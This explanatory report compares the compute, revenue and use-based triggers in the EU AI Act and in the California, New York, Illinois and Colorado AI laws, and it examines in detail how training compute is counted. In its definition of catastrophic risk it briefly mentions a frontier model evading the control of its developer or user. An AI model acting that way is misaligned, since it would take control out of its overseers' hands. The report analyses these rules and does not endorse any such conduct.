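# Triggers for AI obligations: compute, cost, revenue, firm size and number of users

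## What a trigger does and which AI laws use one

Each law on artificial intelligence has a trigger, a condition that determines which companies, models or uses the law's duties apply to. Some triggers are quantities, such as the computing power used to train a model, the cost of that training, the developer's revenue, its number of employees or the number of people who use the product. A quantity needs a threshold, the number at which the trigger takes effect. Other triggers describe a kind of use, such as scoring job applicants, and need no threshold.

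Because legislatures have chosen different triggers, one developer can have safety duties under one law and none under another. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it in Paris and San Francisco. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The company's model used five times that much, so the company has the EU's duties for such models unless it can show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 FLOP, twice what the model used, so the company has no duties under that law, whatever its revenue. The Center for Data Innovation's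 *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 comparison that includes both thresholds, finds no strong technical basis for either.

### Triggers and duties

A trigger determines who must comply with a law's duties, and legislatures can change either the trigger or the duties without changing the other. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 copy California's trigger almost word for word. All three laws apply to a "frontier model", meaning a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. All three laws keep their heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

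The laws that share this trigger impose different duties. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to the statute's text in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Only Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

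One law can also use different triggers for different duties. Under SB 53, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Penalties can also have their own trigger. In New York and Illinois, the civil penalties for breaking these duties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face those penalties.

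Some conditions depend on location, type of institution or purpose rather than size. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

### Two families of duty

The frontier laws address catastrophic risk, which all three states define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or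 user.

The other family of duties concerns unfair decisions about individuals. The main American example is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to automated technology that materially influences a "consequential decision", meaning one about a person's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The developer, which builds or sells the tool, must tell its customers what the tool is for, what kinds of data went into it and where it should not be used. The deployer, which uses the tool on people, must notify them, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. The law is milder than its 2024 predecessor. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, although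 ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to the decisions.

A trigger that suits one family of laws can be useless for the other. The training compute of a three-person company's program for ranking prospective tenants may be a trillionth of California's threshold, yet the Colorado law covers the company if it sells the program to landlords. That law does not cover a frontier laboratory's general chatbot as long as nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid them. The underlying reason, according to Toner and Fist's summary of a series of expert workshops in 2023, is that algorithmic discrimination and many other harms do not come primarily from the most advanced systems. Colorado's law therefore depends on how people use a system, while the frontier laws depend on how a developer built it. The EU's AI Act uses both approaches, with one set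 of rules for "high-risk" uses and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

### Proxies and their two errors

Legislatures define the scope of AI laws with a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the risk they care about. A law that simply applied to "dangerous models" would leave companies guessing whether it covered them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says that some companies would then overcomply out of caution, others would undercomply without meaning to, and the courts would spend years deciding who was covered.

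The drawback is that a trigger matches risk only loosely. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the harm it may cause. The same paper warns that layered proxies like these easily drift from their purpose, especially once companies have a reason to manage the number. Risk also rises gradually, while a threshold applies obligations all at once. This leads to two kinds of mistake, shown in opposite corners of this table.

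| | Developer whose model poses serious risk | Developer whose model poses little risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the threshold** | Has duties, as the legislature intended | Over-inclusion: pays for frameworks, reports and audits with little gain in safety |
| **Below the threshold** | Under-inclusion: has no duties, though its model could do great harm | Has no duties, as the legislature intended |

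A trigger is over-inclusive if, for example, it covers a very large training run that produced a mediocre model. It is under-inclusive if it misses a small company that reaches worrying capabilities through more efficient training, a case the Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised in its review of state bills. Over-inclusion wastes money and may discourage small developers, and these effects are steady and visible. Under-inclusion does no harm until something goes wrong, but for the harms in the frontier laws that could mean dozens of deaths.

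Changing a trigger to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. In May 2024, the California Senate passed a version of SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53, that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations or expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The performance test was meant to catch efficient models in later years that would fall below the compute threshold. A few months later, after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the performance test with a cost test, so the bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. This exempted models that cost less to train, including any that turned out to be dangerous.

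The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also conceded that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom relied on a group of academics for advice on what should come next. The result, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sorts thresholds by what they measure:

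- Properties of the developer, such as headcount or revenue. US workplace-safety rules, for instance, excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs.
- Properties of cost, meaning the resources that went into a model. Training compute belongs here, together with money, data and energy.
- Properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. The authors compare this to the legal limit on lead in children's products, which a laboratory can check.
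- Properties of impact, such as the number of commercial users. The EU's Digital Services Act works this way, with extra duties for platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

They first advise matching the threshold to the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt firms with few employees or little revenue. If it is worried about misuse, it should base the threshold on what the model can do, and if it is worried about widespread disruption, on how many people depend on the model.

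Practical limits also affect which triggers a law can use. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, but test results exist only after training and user numbers only after release. A law cannot sensibly regulate how a developer handles training data if the developer learns only a year later that it is covered. Some quantities have no agreed method of measurement, and some are not visible to outsiders.

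Bommasani and colleagues are therefore wary of generic thresholds based on the developer, such as headcount or revenue. Such thresholds could miss a small company like DeepSeek, which built a very influential model, and cover a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The researchers accept training compute as an easy first filter but not as the only criterion. They find risk tests and measures of real-world impact more promising, but note that it is unclear which tests to trust and hard to count the users of a model that anyone can download.

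SB 53, which Newsom signed about three months later, follows this advice only in part. Its developer-level threshold, $500 million in revenue, applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute line. That keeps out a retailer or bank that only dabbles in AI, but it does nothing about a small company with a powerful model, which was the other concern. SB 53 also has no test of capability or impact to back up the compute figure. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP after weighing criteria such as benchmark results or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

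### Five tests of a trigger

Put together with the risk of evasion, the California Report's advice gives five tests for judging any trigger.

1. It tracks the risk. Those above the threshold really are more dangerous, as a rule, than those below.
2. It is measurable, preferably by someone other than the developer. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that left companies to decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and widespread "null compliance" followed: an outsider could not tell an exempt company from one that ignored the rule.
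3. Developers can know in advance whether they will cross the threshold, early enough to prepare.
4. It is hard to avoid. Toner and Fist draw a parallel with American banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led people to split large payments into smaller ones.
5. It is easy to update. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold itself. In California the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, the first time by January 1, 2027, and the legislature must then pass a new law.

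SB 53 requires the department to weigh early knowledge, simplicity and outside verification in those recommendations, so three of the considerations are already in California law. They can conflict with the first consideration, which is closeness to the danger. For example, testing whether a model can help design a pathogen measures the danger fairly directly, but nobody can run that test until the model exists.

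### Where the laws stand

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments, which set a starting date of January 1, 2027, on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois on July 6, 2026 that Governor JB Pritzker had signed Illinois's law. That law also starts on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028.

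Colorado's first law, SB 24-205, never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, it was signed in May 2024, had its start date delayed from February to June 30, 2026, and faced a federal lawsuit. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 to replace it. Under its text, the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cautioned in May that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay that date.

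The EU amended its AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendments postpone the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A month after the regulation entered into force, the Center for Data Innovation still gave 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models.

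| Law | Aim | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Prevent catastrophic harm | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some costly fine-tuned versions | Never law; governor's veto in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Prevent catastrophic harm | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
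| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Prevent catastrophic harm | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Prevent catastrophic harm | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Both | General-purpose models: presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission. Other systems: high-risk use | In force, with duties starting in stages; many high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
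| Colorado SB 24-205 | Prevent unfair decisions | "High-risk" AI systems, with a partial exemption for small deployers | Never took effect; repeal in May 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Prevent unfair decisions | Automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

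## How the law draws and counts a training-compute line

Before comparing a model's training compute with a legal threshold, a developer has to decide which operations to count. The main training run obviously counts, but it is less obvious whether to include crashed runs, computation used to generate training text with another model, or updates after release. The European Commission has published several pages of counting rules, while the three American states have one sentence each.

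### The EU's two lines

The EU draws two training-compute lines, and the lower one helps decide whether a model is a general-purpose AI model. The AI Act defines these models as ones that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The compute figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The provider of a general-purpose model (the Act's word for the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

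The Commission derived the 10^23 FLOP line from model size. Under the Act's preamble, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and has learned from a large amount of data. The Commission therefore estimated the compute used to train eight models with roughly that many parameters, at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed a different value in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several of its original examples, all below 10^23, were academic or non-profit research projects that the Act was not meant to cover.

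This line is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP generates text and is well past the line, but the Commission would not call it general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model below the line can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

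The Act itself sets the upper line, at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model above the line has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and these put it in the systemic-risk category. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, still has that number, and the law firm Paul, Weiss lists no change to it in a summary of that month's amendments. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The line may soon cover many more companies than it did at first. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

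### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The second condition matters more in practice because developers reserve computing power long before they use it. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities. A provider whose estimate exceeds the threshold has to notify the Commission then, possibly months before the model exists. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains the method.

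The provider can attach an argument that its model does not belong in the category. It can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its compute, using evidence such as benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, or that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The provider bears the burden of proof, and arguments about capabilities must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards do not support the provider's case because, in the Commission's view, a very capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks. They count only toward the provider's duty to reduce those risks.

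The timing also favors the Commission, because filing an argument does not delay the extra duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider whose arguments fail has had these duties since the model met the threshold. If the arguments succeed, the duties end only on the day the provider hears of the decision. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can later designate the model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

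If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can put the model in the category itself, and the duties still run from the moment the model qualified. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission compares a model with "the most advanced models" at the time of notification, so the standard changes over time. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 should therefore find it easier to contest the presumption than a company that notified the Commission of an equally capable model in August 2025.

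### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies further train someone else's model. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, and its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

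The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. A single absolute threshold would cover modest changes to very large models and miss drastic changes to small ones.

The modifier may not know how much compute the original took, since developers often keep the figure secret. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. Oddly, a developer's secrecy can therefore lower its customers' limit. If the original developer discloses its 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, its customers can use up to 1.2 × 10^25 before they become providers, but the limit is only about 3.3 × 10^24 if it discloses nothing and they cannot estimate the figure.

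A modifier that meets the one-third test on an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of risk duties. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the one-third test never applies to the original provider. Anything that provider does to its model after the large pre-training run begins is part of the same model's lifecycle, and the compute is added to the same total. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach a third today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

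### The American line and its origin

California, New York and Illinois use the same 10^26 line and the same sentence on how to count toward it. That sentence adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the compute used for the original training run. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Without this rule, a developer might count only the pre-training run.

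The threshold of 10^26 operations is older than any of these laws. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models," which it defined in two ways, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. One definition was broad and concerned dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. The other applied until the Department of Commerce wrote technical criteria, and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The state legislatures kept the general threshold and left out the biological one, so a model trained on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations would have met the order's definition but falls far below the states'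 threshold.

The federal government has not replaced it with another number. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a Trump administration order creating a voluntary scheme for frontier models left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute figure. The firm also writes that only a handful of models have exceeded 10^26 operations so far, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

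SB 53 once also covered foundation models below the compute threshold. The bill's sponsors excluded those models as one of the changes they made in response to opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

The state definitions also determine when a company becomes a frontier developer. Under the California text in AGORA and the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, a company qualifies once it starts training a model on which it "has used, or intends to use" the required compute. A company that begins a run planned for 1.5 × 10^26 operations is therefore covered from the start. The engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315 also covers someone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, but it lacks the words about intent. An Illinois developer could therefore argue that its model is not a frontier model until training has used more than 10^26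 operations.

Companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes of the New York law. A company that retrains someone else's model is a harder case. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights, the learned parameters, for anyone to download and run. A second firm adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The resulting model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations in total, so it is a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer by how much compute "the person" used, and two readings seem defensible. On one, the model has no frontier developer, because neither firm used 10^26 operations. A regulator could instead argue that the law's sentence on counting compute includes the original run, whoever paid for it, so the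 second firm is covered.

Under the EU's one-third rule, the second firm becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model because it used well over 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the original 8 × 10^25. A similar but narrow gap exists at lower compute levels. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, yet the modifier is below a third and the original provider is below the line. With one modifier, the total cannot exceed about 1.33 × 10^25 before one of the two companies has duties. On the first reading of the American texts, it could approach 2 × 10^26.

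The final version of SB 1047 had a separate rule for fine-tuned models, but it would not have closed the American gap. The rule would have applied to anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model and spent enough doing so, but only if the bill already covered the original model. The first firm's model, at 8 × 10^25 operations, would have been too small for the bill to cover. SB 53 has no separate rule for fine-tuned models.

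### A worked count

For most language models, developers can estimate pre-training compute with a short formula, which the European Commission includes in its guidelines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model reads in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

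Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU's upper line and a little over a third of the American one. At this point the developer must notify the Commission but has no duties in California, however large its revenue.

The Commission's second method calculates the same total from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the Commission's example, an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilization, 20,000 of them would need about 42 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knows the size of the data center and the length of the run can use this method to check the developer's figure.

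Now suppose the developer spends another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning. The total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model in all three states. If only pre-training counted, the model would remain well below the threshold.

Even this result depends on which parts of reinforcement learning count. The model first generates attempts, at about two operations per parameter for each token, and training then updates the parameters on some of them, at the full six operations. If the model generates 50 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on 12.5 trillion, the first step takes 4 × 10^25 operations and the second 3 × 10^25. Counting both steps brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26, while counting only the updates brings it to 6.6 × 10^25, well under the line. Counting both is the better reading, because the state laws include "computing for" reinforcement learning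 and the attempts are an essential part of it, but no state has yet spelled this out.

The Commission counts training compute in two ways. For ordinary general-purpose models, it counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. To decide whether a model has passed 10^25 floating-point operations, it uses the cumulative total, including compute used to generate training data.

The formula applies only to dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its legal status. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, pre-training would take roughly 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's upper line.

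The Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, and it counts every operation equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers. The states have set no margin of error or counting method. The example exceeds the states' line by 6%, so a developer whose honest estimate was 10% too low would conclude that it had no duties.

### What is hard to count

Under the Commission's general rule, a provider should count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines apply this rule to several disputed items.

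| Use of computing power | Counts toward the EU's 10^25 line? |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the models whose weights go into a merged model | Yes |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score attempts in reinforcement learning | No |
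| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Evaluations and deliberate attacks to find weaknesses | No |

**Synthetic data** is training material that a model generates. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other material on the internet.

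The total depends heavily on how the rules treat distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model has a trillion parameters, took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and generates 2 trillion tokens for the smaller one. Generating them takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, which count toward the smaller model's total. The 2 × 10^26 operations used to train the stronger model don't count, even though much of the smaller model's ability comes from that training. The state laws have no rule on either amount. A California court would have to decide whether producing the data was part of "the original training run".

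**When a large run crashes**, developers resume it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The work up to the checkpoint clearly counts. The work lost between the checkpoint and the crash probably doesn't count under the Commission's general rule, although the guidelines do not discuss crashes. They do exclude failed experiments in generating synthetic data, as long as the developer throws the results away.

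In the state laws, the phrase "was trained using" also suggests counting only the computation that contributed to the final model, but the wording about intent complicates this. A company that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and abandons it at 7 × 10^25 is a frontier developer under California and New York law during the run. The laws do not make clear whether it stops being one when it abandons the run.

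**Merged models** combine the weights of two or more existing models, sometimes by simple averaging. The EU adds up the training compute of all of them. But developers often merge variants of one parent. For example, two variants of a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations might each have had a further 5 × 10^24 of fine-tuning. The merged model comes to 1.7 × 10^26 if the parent's compute is counted twice, and 9 × 10^25 if it is counted once. Counting it once makes more sense, because the operations happened only once, but neither the Commission nor the states have said so. The state texts refer to an original run and "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular, and do not address merging.

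**Continual learning** means that a developer keeps training a model after release, so its compute total never becomes final. The American counting rule has no cut-off date. A model released at 9 × 10^25 operations, with monthly updates of 3 × 10^24, would become a frontier model with its fourth update, and the developer would then have to start reporting safety incidents. Whether the developer must also publish a transparency report depends on whether the updated model counts as a "new frontier model", which is unclear because the model has already been on sale for months.

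The EU AI Act's preamble describes the cumulative total as computing used to improve a model "prior to deployment", which suggests the count stops at release. But the Commission tells providers to monitor compute throughout the model's life, and it treats later versions by the same provider as the same model.

New York is the state most likely to settle these questions first. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act, while the agency in charge of SB 53 has no comparable power. New York's rules would not bind the other two states, but the statutes' sentences on counting compute are nearly identical, and developers would have good reason to use one method everywhere.

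### A presumption and a fixed line

In the EU, passing the compute line is normally enough to put a model in the systemic-risk category but not necessary, because the Commission can designate models below it. In the American states, passing the line is both necessary and sufficient. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* draws the same contrast between the AI Act and the placeholder in Biden's order, which is where the states got their number.

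A rebuttable presumption can correct errors in both directions. Suppose the 1.06 × 10^26 model performs no better than models with a tenth of the compute. Its developer can submit the test results in the EU and ask to be exempted, but has no such option in California. Conversely, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations creates no duties for its developer under SB 53, even if its test results are alarming, while in the EU it would already be far above the line.

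These corrections take time and reduce certainty. The Commission needs staff who can judge technical evidence, some of it about models that do not exist yet, and the provider has to comply while it waits. Two companies with similar models might also get different decisions. With a fixed line, a developer that can count its operations knows whether it is covered without asking anyone.

The chance to contest being covered by a law matters less when the duties are light. SB 53 imposes only light duties on frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Wrongly including such a company does little damage, so California loses little by not letting developers argue that they should be excluded. The EU requires every provider in the category, large or small, to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, so wrongful inclusion there is a heavier burden.

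A fixed line makes accurate counting more important. In the EU, a provider whose model lands just above 10^25 can still contest the obligations based on what the model can do, and the Commission can apply them to a dangerous model just below the line. In the states, a small disagreement over how to count discarded samples or a shared parent model can decide whether a developer has any duties, yet the states have given developers much less guidance than the EU has. Under SB 53, which is already in force, developers have to make those choices themselves.

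## Whether training compute still tracks danger

Careful counting is worthwhile only if training compute is a good guide to how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* make the fullest case that it is. Their argument has four premises:

1. More training compute makes a general-purpose model more capable.
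2. A more capable model can do more harm.
3. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, so duties can apply during training.
4. Compute on this scale is expensive, so a threshold covers only a few rich companies.

Both works conclude that compute is the best first filter available. A regulator should use it to decide which models to examine, then use the results to decide which safeguards to require. Neither treats compute as a measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy".

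### More compute, more capability

The first premise comes from scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that relate a model's compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss falls steadily as compute rises. Models with lower loss usually do better on practical tasks, but this relationship is less reliable. Larger models did worse on some tasks, at least for a while, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

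Hooker (2024) objects in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that small models often outperform large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored well below Llama-3 8B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model. Hooker attributes this to better data and training methods.

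These examples are weaker evidence against the premise than they seem. Hooker compares parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. A threshold can also work as a first filter as long as the most dangerous models are above it, even if some models below it outperform some above it. On this point, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

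Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how closely training compute tracks performance in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. Ten times as much compute raised a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, but it accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Efficiency varied widely below the frontier. Even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th.

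The frontier figure is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute that may be too high. Mertens and colleagues report that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best early model in their data, Llama 2 70B, and the best late one, GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for a model of its size. That would put GPT-4.5 at roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates 6.4 × 10^25. If the lower figure is right, compute explains much less of the improvement.

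Hooker also objects that nobody can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale, so no particular number is justified. Heim and Koessler accept the uncertainty but argue that regulators should look at the largest models first, because those are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before. That is a good reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't support 10^26 over any other number. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), most supporters of SB 1047 defended 10^26 as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4 and Claude 3. The number hasn't changed, although newer models have since replaced that generation.

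### More capability, more harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons for the second premise. Many abilities have both good and bad uses, so a model that finds security flaws for defenders can find them for attackers. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so the models' failures can do more harm.

But harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope. A model that could help cripple a hospital network may be much less dangerous two years later, after hospitals have used similar models to fix their software. Some narrow models, especially in biology, may be dangerous even if their training used a tiny fraction of the compute set by either threshold.

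Hooker points out that familiar harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, already grow with scale in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. But the American frontier laws concern mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and other rules have to deal with toxic text wherever it appears.

Because each step in the argument is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call for better evidence before imposing heavier duties. In their view, compute alone can justify notifying a regulator, testing the model and taking a few precautions that the developer may later drop, but costly permanent safeguards should depend on test results. SB 53's reporting duties for smaller frontier developers fit this advice well. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks fits it only if the Commission varies the required measures according to what each model can do.

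### Early to know and expensive to buy

The third premise is the strongest, because developers already have to estimate a large run's compute to budget for it. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator can check that estimate against billing records without seeing trade secrets. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs more than measuring its compute, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that two competent evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model.

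The fourth premise weakens with time. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million. They also cited evidence that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continues, the cost of reaching either threshold will halve roughly every two years, and the law will cover smaller companies even though models trained with that much compute are no more dangerous than before.

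### Less compute for the same capability

Efficiency gains are the most serious problem for a fixed compute threshold. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, but researchers disagree widely about how much less.

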